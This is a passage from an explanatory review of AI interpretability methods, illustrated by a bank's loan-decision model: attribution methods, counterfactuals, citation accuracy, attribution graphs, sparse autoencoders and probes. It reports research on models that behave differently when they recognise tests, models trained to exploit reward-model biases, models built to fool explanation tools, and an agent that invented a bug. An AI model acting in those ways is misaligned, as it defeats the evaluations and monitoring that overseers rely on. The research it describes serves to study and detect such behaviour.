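The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate effects, each fact's share depends only on its own effect. The theorem also requires a type of model flexible enough to behave one way near the café's income and another way further off, as neural networks can. The baseline must include incomes outside the range she is asking about. The input must be able to take more than a few values, so the theorem applies to an income but not to a word that is either present or absent. If the model itself is linear, attributions do answer her question.

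This is a worst-case result, and explanation methods might work better on models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only small changes to the input did better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the images.

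They recommend running the model on the changed input instead. If the officer wants to know about $500, she can add $500 and look. To find out whether a model is sensitive to a fact at all, she could try n random changes to it. Her chance of detecting an effect larger than ε within a range δ is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where L limits how fast the output can change. If L is 1, five runs give her a 92% chance of detecting a change of more than 1% in the output when she varies the fact by up to 5%. To search ten facts that might matter only in combination, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that she would need about 20,000 runs for a 90% chance. A language model's output may also jump suddenly, which makes L large and five runs too few.

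### When attribution methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give different answers about the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often run into this. One described a loan denial for which one method counted a bankruptcy towards the denial and another counted it against. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and eight models, and found frequent disagreement about which features mattered most, in what order and in which direction. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists relied on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

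Methods that disagree may often both be right. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that the disagreement comes mainly from methods measuring different effects, and that changing the baseline can make a relevant feature irrelevant. For example, one method might compare the café with the average applicant, while another compares it with an applicant who has no income. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that a disagreement is informative only when the methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and alter the input in the same way. A loan officer looking at two bar charts can't tell whether they meet these conditions.

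Even with a single method, the explanation depends on what the bank counts as a fact. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) consider a dataset that contains the same information twice in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Suppose the café's application lists its income both per month and per year, and the software infers hidden facts from the known ones. The payment history's share then changes from −0.30 to about −0.33, and each income entry gets about +0.017 instead of zero, even though the model's output is the same.

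If the software fills in hidden facts without regard to the known ones, it can produce impossible applications, such as one with a monthly income of $8,000 and a yearly income of $20,000. Kumar and colleagues point out that the model's training data contained nothing like this, so its scores for such applications may be a poor guide to how it scores real ones.

### Why text is harder than a table

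A table has a column for each fact, but it's less clear how to divide a covering letter into parts. If software deletes "not" from "we have not missed a payment", it reverses the sentence's meaning, though "not" means almost nothing on its own. If it deletes a third of the words at random, the model gets a text unlike anything people write. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that the usual tests of whether attributions are faithful have the same problem, because they delete words too.

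A language model can also fill in information removed from its input. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), models may still detect an opinion in a text after researchers remove every word that expresses one, and may refuse to answer when the text looks too strange. The café's application might score 0.20 with or without the missed payments because the model associates small cafés with default. An attribution can only divide the score among parts of the input, so it doesn't separately show the effect of what the model learned in training.

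Attribution methods also need a number to explain. When the output is the single word "decline", the obvious choice is that word's probability, but for a two-page credit memo someone has to decide which number to use. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) says that attribution methods are still largely limited to closed-ended outputs. Software also usually picks each token partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. *llmSHAP* (2025) shows that Shapley values then lose their mathematical guarantees, and restores them by saving the first output for each version of the input and reusing it. The shares are then consistent with the saved outputs, but different outputs could have given different shares.

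Rewording an application or reordering its facts can also change the answer. An attribution to income or payment history can't explain this, because both stay the same.

Scoring whole sections of a prompt instead of individual words simplifies the problem. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) did this for four fields, using the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value. Software can try all 16 combinations of four fields, whereas a 300-word letter has too many combinations to run.

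### Testing attributions on language models

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) applied SHAP to four small open models that predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring financial licences. The models got each case as a list of facts and gave a probability. Each loan application had 21 facts, and SHAP needed about 440 runs of the model per application, even with an efficient approximation.

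The researchers also asked each model whether each fact would push its prediction up, down or neither way. On average, the answers matched the SHAP results for 25% to 57% of the facts, depending on the model and the prompt. Random guessing would match a third. The paper suggests the models were reacting to the names of the facts, such as "profit", rather than describing how they used the facts.

The mismatch is real, but it doesn't show which side was wrong. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is a good reason not to treat SHAP as the truth about a neural network. The question was also about each fact in general, not about particular cases. And these models were poor at the task. On loans, the best one ranked a repaid loan above an unpaid one only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

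*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) found that language models and a conventional model ranked the importance of the same loan facts differently. Two models can use different facts, so this difference isn't necessarily an error. The researchers removed applicants' addresses from the data, partly to stop the language models from using what they had learned about places. That was sensible for a fair comparison, but it meant the attributions could not reveal any effect of postcode.

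A more direct test is to change something and see whether the attribution predicted the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this with 116 features inside a language model. The size of a feature's SHAP value correlated weakly with the size of its actual effect (0.26 to 0.28), and SHAP did not significantly predict the effect's direction. A loan officer relying on attributions this weak would have some idea which facts mattered but not whether they helped or hurt the café.

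*Shapley in Context* (2026) is more favourable. It argues that Shapley values with a fixed baseline suit financial text because they satisfy conditions drawn from how finance professionals think about risk, though it concedes that they take a lot of computing. This argument supports using them to divide a risk score among the inputs, but it doesn't help with the café owner's question about $500.

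### "The answer would change if..."

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explanations that could help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future. The software looks for an input x′ that gives the desired output and is as close as possible to the real one:

minimise d(x, x′) such that f(x′) = "approve"

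For the café, the result might be that the model would have answered "approve" if the monthly income had been $7,400 instead of $6,000. This is much closer to what the owner wants to know than a share of −0.30, and such statements could be useful in a notice to an applicant. The officer can also check it by running the model once.

The difficulty is choosing d, the measure of how far apart two applications are. Somebody has to decide whether $1,400 more a month is a bigger change than another year in business. There may be several true counterfactuals, and if the software shows only the one about income, the owner won't learn that a different postcode would also have led to approval. A counterfactual also describes the model, not the café. If the owner raises her income by opening until midnight, her costs will change too, and the model may still produce "decline".

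Searching through possible changes to a long text is slow, so researchers have tried asking language models for counterfactuals about their own answers. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), the changes that models suggested to data about people's incomes altered the models' answers 97% of the time on average, but many were larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the suggestions altered the answer. Across all the datasets, the models found the smallest change about 15% of the time, and more capable models were not clearly better at it.

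Even if it's true that the bank's model would approve the café if it earned $50,000 a month, knowing this doesn't help the owner. If the officer knew that the output changed only once as income rose, she could find the threshold herself by repeatedly halving the range. Starting from a range of $16,000, ten runs would bring her within $16 of it. She couldn't do this with a covering letter, which has no such range to halve. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested only questions with two possible answers and says that its findings may not carry over to open-ended writing.

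### Links to sources

If the model cites the bank's rule about businesses under two years old and links to the lending policy, the officer can check the rule more easily. But the link doesn't show why the model recommended "decline".

A citation may not show where a model's claim came from. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study by van Dort and Heuss of a model that retrieves documents before it answers. They found that whether the model attaches a citation is separate from whether its statement came from the cited passage. A model could therefore state something it learned in pretraining and cite a document on the same subject.

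Links are still useful if the documents support the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on 130 research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, and GPT-5.4 scored 48% although all its links worked.

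More searching made the models' citations less reliable. When GPT-5.4 could use its tools twice, the cited pages supported 79% of its claims, but at 150 uses they supported only 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the decline.

The true figures may be somewhat better. Another language model judged whether the pages supported the claims, and the researchers checked only 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand. Their program also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the unlinked sentences before it, so some failures may come from sentences the link was never meant to support. Still, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* also describes an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, which found that about 30% of statements by GPT-4o with web search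 were unsupported. None of this measures how well a model cites a bank's internal documents, which Onweller and colleagues did not test.

Some references don't exist. *GhostCite* (2026) checked 331,809 references written by language models and classed 50.3% as invalid. The officer would quickly notice a nonexistent reference because she would find nothing to open. A real page that doesn't contain the claim is harder to catch because she has to read it.

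How often a chatbot cites sources is not a good guide to its accuracy either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots and found no significant relationship between the two, though a study that small could easily have missed a moderate one. GPT-5 cited sources in 98% of its answers but was right less often than Gemini 3 Pro, which cited them in 85%.

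### What a partial explanation can catch

An explanation can leave out most of what a model does and still reveal that the model relies on something it shouldn't. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME highlighted the parts of each image that mattered to the prediction, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

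LIME also revealed a problem that nobody had planted. A program that sorted online messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism was right 94% of the time on test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the message headers, almost always in the atheism group. On ordinary websites about religion, it was right only 57% of the time. People with no training in machine learning could usually tell from the explanations that a version trained without many of these words would do better on those websites, although that version had scored lower on the original test.

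This is good evidence that attributions can help people find faults, but these faults were obvious once pointed out. Anyone can see that snow is no reason to classify a dog as a wolf. A loan officer would likewise see the problem with a heavy weight on a postcode, but she might accept one on "seasonal" without realising that the model was overreacting to it.

An attribution that shows no problem is much weaker evidence. If the two facts in the earlier table had been postcode and payment history, the postcode would have received an attribution of zero even though it moved the score by 0.10 each time. A developer could also arrange this deliberately. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the unrealistic inputs that SHAP generates, so SHAP's explanations made them look fair. The bank could use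 attributions to find suspicious inputs that nobody had thought to test, but it would still have to swap postcodes in real applications to rule out an effect.

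## How much of a model's internal working can be read?

The loan officer can find out that a postcode matters by swapping postcodes, but not how the model gets from the postcode to "decline". That requires looking at the model's activations. One of the most detailed ways to do this is to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a model got from one prompt to one token of output.

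Two 2025 papers from Anthropic introduced the current version. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) set out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. Replacing Dallas with Oakland and getting "Sacramento" wouldn't show which it did, because the model could have memorised that too.

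### Building an attribution graph

The first step is to replace part of the model with something more readable. Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a block of artificial neurons, which processes each token separately. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers train a substitute for these blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. It uses features much as a sparse autoencoder does, but it learns to imitate a step of the calculation instead of rebuilding activations that are already there. Its prediction of what the neurons in layer ℓ will output is

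ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} a_k

where a_k lists the strengths of the features at layer k, and W_{k→ℓ} turns them into contributions to layer ℓ. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

In a smaller research model, the best version of the substitute chose the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest cases. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which contain whatever the features missed, and set the attention step to what it did in the original model. The output matches the original exactly only because of these corrections.

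Next they trace influence. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the strength of s and w is the weight of the connection. Fixing the attention step makes these contributions add up. Suppose that in the bank's model a "missed payment" feature has strength 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "high risk" feature, so it contributes 2. A "steady income" feature contributes 3 × −0.2 = −0.6, and an error node contributes 0.9. The total is 2.3, and nobody can say what the 0.9 stands for.

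Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software prunes the graph. It estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths and drops the weakest nodes. This usually removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes may remain, and the researchers group related ones by hand. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to activate "say Austin". "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin", so the model seems to have used both the two-step route and a shortcut.

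The graph describes the substitute, which might work differently from the original model. The last step is therefore to change features in the original and check whether the effects match the graph. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the prompt still contained "Dallas".

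### A diagnosis, and what the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model a medical question. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which one other symptom to ask about, the model answered "visual disturbances". In the graph, features for pregnancy and then blood pressure contributed most to features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for its other symptoms. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

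This explanation includes the findings that mattered most and the main alternative, so a doctor could compare both with her own view of the patient. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that a single brief case doesn't justify trusting medical answers without a human expert. In another of their cases, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model sensibly suggested asking about chest pain. They couldn't tell from the graph for that case whether the model had accounted for how likely chest pain was under each of two diagnoses.

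*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The estimate is based on impression rather than a count, and the published examples all come from the successful quarter. According to the paper, even in those examples the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One reason is error nodes, which contribute to other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so tracing stops when it reaches one. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues use to illustrate their measures, readable nodes supplied about 80% of the inputs, weighted by importance, but only about 61% of the influence on the output ran through readable features all the way from the prompt. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask for malicious software and the model refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were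 error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

The method holds the attention step fixed, which removes another part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options, and the model chose (B), 1945. According to the graph, it chose "B" because of a feature that responds to text after "(b)". The model had picked out 1945 in the attention step, so the graph doesn't show how it did that. A bank that gives its model two labelled options, approve and decline, might well get a graph that doesn't show how the model picked between them.

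The graphs also show only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. The researchers traced this partly to features for familiar names, which had weakened the "can't answer" features. They had to compare prompts about known and unknown people to find this.

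In one experiment on post-training, researchers studied a model that a developer had deliberately trained to satisfy known biases in reward models, including a bias towards chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing reward-model biases contributed to this answer, and suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". But the stronger contributions came directly from features for things like herbs, which are unrelated to chocolate or bias. Fine-tuning had apparently connected recipes in general to chocolate. If the bank's fine-tuning connected ordinary details of an application to "decline" in the same way, an analyst could look for a "bad postcode" feature and not find one.

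### The case against sparse autoencoders

All of this depends on features that mean roughly what their names suggest, and researchers have become less confident that sparse autoencoders and related tools find such features. Much of the doubt comes from comparing them with a linear probe, which is about as simple as a reading of activations can be:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model. Researchers take labelled texts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and choose the weights w and the constant b so that the score separates the two groups. Each probe finds one direction for one question, which researchers must choose in advance.

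In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared a plain linear probe with a detector built on a few readable features from a sparse autoencoder. They trained both to detect harmful requests, then tested them on kinds of jailbreak, or trick for getting round a model's safety training, that neither had seen. They expected the feature-based detector to handle new tricks better because it had less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns, but it did worse than the linear probe. The autoencoder did help them find accidental patterns in their own data, though they thought simpler methods could probably have found those too. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

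In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same over a wider range of datasets. Probes built on autoencoder features did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe. The researchers also got similar results without autoencoders when spotting bad data and misleading correlations, tasks where autoencoders had at first looked promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the project, they admit that they repeatedly believed promising results that disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

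Another test is whether an autoencoder finds the right features. Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but the result undermines the common argument that if an autoencoder rebuilds activations well, it must have found the model's own concepts.

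In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the Google DeepMind team gives up the aim of completely reverse-engineering models and turns to specific safety problems with measurable results. The researchers say that in their 2024 work on autoencoders, they spent months improving measures such as reconstruction error without knowing how low the error had to be for the tool to be useful.

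*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents work at Anthropic as a model of better practice. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misbehaviour and got a rate of 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. By that account, when researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), a member of the DeepMind team, stresses that this simple adjustment worked better than more complex methods. Some researchers regret the shift to pragmatic interpretability. One replied to the team that important discoveries rarely come from people who can say in advance what the discoveries will be good for, citing Newton and Darwin.

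### What defenders say

Marks, one of the two researchers behind the hiring study described earlier, replied that detecting harmful requests was the wrong test, because even an autoencoder that perfectly broke down a model's activations might not produce detectors that work better on new jailbreaks. He thought the experiment tested whether detectors work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that the result would count against interpretability in general as much as against autoencoders. A DeepMind researcher answered that if a tool does clearly worse on a task people care about than one that takes far fewer resources, that still counts against the tool.

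Marks also thinks that critics expected too much. He never assumed that autoencoders would give a complete and accurate account of a model, and he holds that if interpretability is ever to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He cares most about being able to remove a known bad influence when no data isolates it. He and his colleagues had shown this with a program that relied on gender when it classified short biographies. They reduced that reliance by switching off the features that seemed to concern gender, without using any examples labelled by gender. He concedes that deleting gendered words from the texts later turned out to work well too. Another researcher asked whether people willing to put in the effort couldn't usually just collect the missing data.

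The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. Both accept that autoencoders can suggest hypotheses, and neither claims that current ones recover a model's true concepts. A linear probe would be the better choice for the bank if it already knew what to look for. If it didn't know why its model declined so many florists, an autoencoder's list of unusually active features might give an analyst some hypotheses, which she could test by changing the applications.

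A probe can also be misleading because it may detect information the model doesn't use. The café's postcode is in the application, so a probe would probably find some trace of it in the activations even if the postcode had no effect on the model's output, "decline".

### Translating activations into sentences

An expert still has to interpret a list of features, so some researchers train language models to do this. One kind, called an activation oracle, takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. An analyst could give the oracle the activations from just before "decline" and ask which parts of the application the model was responding to.

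A natural-language autoencoder doesn't need questions with known answers. One part turns the activations x into a written description, and another part, which sees only the description, tries to turn it back into activations x̂. Training reduces the difference

|x − x̂|²

so a description earns a good score if it contains what the second part needs. In principle, the analyst gets a paragraph where a sparse autoencoder would give her a list of features to interpret.

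These methods can express relationships that single features can't, such as a late payment that the bank caused. They also require far more resources, and because a language model now writes the explanations, these can again be plausible but unfaithful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post critical of the DeepMind team's new approach, objects that the language model can invent the reasoning an auditor wants to monitor. It adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description.

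A small reconstruction error doesn't show the analyst that a translation is right. A description could include a false detail and still let the second part rebuild most of the activations, or it could carry information in odd phrasing that means something else to a human reader. She could test the translator on models with a planted secret, like the model organisms described earlier, where researchers know the correct answer. Success would be encouraging, but it would show only that the translator can find the kinds of secrets that people plant.

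She should also compare the translator with a model that sees only the application, because a translation such as "a café with missed payments" may contain only what anyone could guess from the text. The strongest check, also used with attribution graphs, is to change the activations that supposedly carry "missed payments" and see whether "decline" changes. If it does, the translation has identified something that affects the output, but it may have omitted other influences.

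### Words a model could have used

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published a cheaper method from Anthropic in July 2026. Their Jacobian lens turns the activations at one point into a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model produce, now or later. To build it, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations h at one layer would change the activations at the last layer, and average this over many positions in 1,000 texts:

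J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

They then use the model's own final step, a matrix W that turns activations into a score for every token:

scores = W · norm(J h)

where norm is a standard rescaling. Averaging matters because it picks out what the activations generally dispose the model to say, apart from their use in one particular sentence.

For example, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the list at the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained it. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, swaps like this produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

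Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these word directions can describe. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a model's activations at any layer, yet it has an outsized effect on reasoning. In a further test with 90 prompts, they used another method to find a direction for the unspoken intermediate concept, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Exchanging only the part inside changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Exchanging only the part outside did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they stopped it from influencing the J-space. A natural-language autoencoder's description could therefore rebuild 90% of the activations and still miss the part that decides the answer.

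Most of what a model does, such as recalling simple facts or writing grammatically, relies on the remaining 90% and doesn't involve the J-space, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

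In another test, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was. Information can therefore affect what a model writes without appearing in the lens, and may appear there only once somebody asks about it.

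This could easily happen with a postcode. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that behaviour reinforced strongly enough in training may bypass the J-space, as other routine processing does. The bank's model has learned from thousands of past files, so declining certain postcodes might have become routine. The researchers don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a model's bad behaviour.

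The lens has practical limits too. It has one direction per token, so a concept that takes two words may appear in pieces or not at all. Roughly the first third of the layers give mostly noise, and some lists from later layers make no sense to the researchers. Even a clear list of concepts doesn't show how the model used them. If an officer saw "missed", "error" and "bank", she wouldn't know whether the model had allowed for the bank's error or counted the missed payments against the café.

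Post-training changes what the lens finds. In a base model, words of sympathy appeared mostly when the model began to answer somebody who had mentioned a death. After post-training, they often appeared while the model was still processing the user's message. On questions with no agreed right answer, the researchers also made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it normally rejected. The word "BUT" then ranked high in the lens, much higher than in the base model. The visible text seldom gave any sign of this, so someone who read only the text would usually have missed a useful warning. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had been made to choose.

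Developers can also train the J-space indirectly. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever somebody interrupted a task and asked for them, then tested it without interruptions. In a set of cases where an agent had invented a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "truth" had become more prominent in the lens, and removing the directions for such words raised the score to 0.22. This strengthens the evidence that the lens reads something the model uses. It also means a bank can't assume the lens will work the same way after its vendor trains the model again.

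### Inside a bank

Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, quantitative analysts at Barclays, propose in *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) that banks monitor language models by examining their internals, partly to meet regulators' demands for explanations. They illustrate the idea with experiments on financial tasks, including analyzing sentiment and detecting bias. Such experiments can show that a model has internal features related to a financial task, and that changing those features changes its output. The monitoring is still a proposal, and it is not yet known whether it would catch real faults in a bank's daily work or satisfy a regulator.

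The hiring study is a more concrete precedent. Removing the model's directions for race and sex reduced bias, and it didn't require understanding the rest of the model. The bank could try the same with postcodes and use the swapped applications to check whether it worked.

Full explanations of individual decisions are much further off. Lindsey and colleagues write that when the method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph for one token of one answer within ten minutes and get the overall picture in one to two hours, with more time needed for validation. An analyst at the bank who spent an hour and a half on each of 40 refusals would need 60 hours. If their estimated success rate of a quarter held for loan applications, she would have a satisfying account of about ten. She might notice in those ten that the model reacts too strongly to seasonal income, test this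 on several hundred edited applications, and tell the loan officers. An officer with twenty minutes for the café's application could use that warning but couldn't have produced it, and a graph of the café's refusal would probably be no use to her.

Once built, the Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so it is fast enough to run on every application. A bank could show the officer the top ten words. But the method was developed for researchers, who can test a suspicious word by changing the activations. An officer would have to guess what "risk" or "area" meant for the café, and she might easily read her own reasons into them.

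Most users can't use these tools, because they require access to a model's activations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for building attribution graphs on models with public weights. A bank that runs such a model could use the software, though after fine-tuning the model it would have to check that the readable features still fit. If the bank rents a closed model instead, it would have to ask the developer to do the analysis and couldn't repeat it.

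## Can a language model be built to be readable?

Attribution graphs and probes examine a finished model that nobody designed to be readable. A developer could instead restrict a model during training so that people can follow at least part of its calculation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions, rather than black boxes with explanations attached.

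Many explanations are simple models that imitate the original model, such as the short formula that LIME fits. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, points out that if the imitation always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box, and if it sometimes differs, some of the explanations must be wrong. An imitation that agrees with the bank's model on 90% of applications is wrong about the other 10%, and the loan officer can't tell whether the café's application is among them.

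The imitation may also use different facts from the original model. Rudin describes a model that predicts from age and criminal record whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation could match most of the predictions by using race. Its explanation for a predicted arrest could then be that the man is black, although the original model never uses race.

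This argument doesn't apply to every explanation. For example, the statement "The model would approve this application with a different postcode" can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model.

Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate. She reports that complex and simple models often don't differ significantly in accuracy when the data are a table of meaningful facts. For example, COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest, needs more than 130 facts about each person, but a model with three short rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. Even if clerks mistype only 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, they could see the omission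 and allow for it.

### From a table to a case file

The café's file might hold sixty pages of bank statements, a lease and a covering letter. A scorecard can't take these documents as input, so Rudin's claim about accuracy applies only after somebody has turned them into a table.

She worked with similarly messy data on a project that predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets and accounting records for cables from as far back as the 1890s. On the same version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again, and its most accurate models were simple. So a file full of text doesn't rule out a simple model at the last step, but a person or another model still has to read the text. If a language model does that, the bank would like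 that step to be readable too.

### Named concepts, and what leaks through them

A concept bottleneck forces a model to describe its input in named concepts before it produces an answer:

x → c → y

Here x is the input, c is a list of concept strengths and y is the answer. In the simplest version, the answer depends on a weighted sum of the strengths. MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* gives the example of a model that identifies "yellow legs" and "blue wings" in a photograph before it outputs "barn swallow". The bank's version might use "missed payments", "steady income" and "high debts". If the officer knew that the strength of one of these was wrong, she could correct it and recalculate the answer.

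The developer needs training examples that people or software have labelled with both the concepts and the answers. If the list of concepts leaves out something important, the model becomes less accurate.

A bottleneck can also fail because extra information leaks through the concepts. Each strength is a decimal number, and training adjusts it towards whatever value leads to the right answer. Suppose the model gives "steady income" a strength of 0.8 for one café and 0.6 for an otherwise identical café in another postcode. The postcode then affects the recommendation, but the officer sees only a rather low value for income. Correcting the strength would still have exactly the effect that the sum predicts, even though the name "steady income" doesn't cover everything the strength represents.

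In March 2026, De Santis and colleagues at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan presented a way to add a bottleneck to a trained vision model. A sparse autoencoder first picks out features the model has learned. A language model that can process images then names these features and marks which training images contain each one. The researchers use these labels to train the bottleneck, which can use at most five concepts per prediction. MIT News reports that the resulting model was more accurate than other bottleneck models on tasks such as identifying birds and skin lesions, but less accurate than ordinary black-box models.

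The limit of five concepts means fewer values can carry extra information, but any of the five strengths can still carry some. The researchers list this leakage as a problem for future work. Their concepts also depend on a sparse autoencoder and on names given by a language model, so the doubts about both apply here.

### Cutting the connections

A concept bottleneck leaves everything before the concepts unreadable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole calculation readable by removing most of the connections in small language models. They trained the models on Python code, and after every training step they kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

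They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. For each task, a program removed as much of the model as it could while the rest still performed well. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than the equivalent circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another tracks whether it is single or double, and an attention step copies that information to the end of the text.

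Another task was to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sat inside another. The circuit showed that the model decided by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. In this case, reading the model let people predict a mistake before they had seen it, as the loan officer would want to do.

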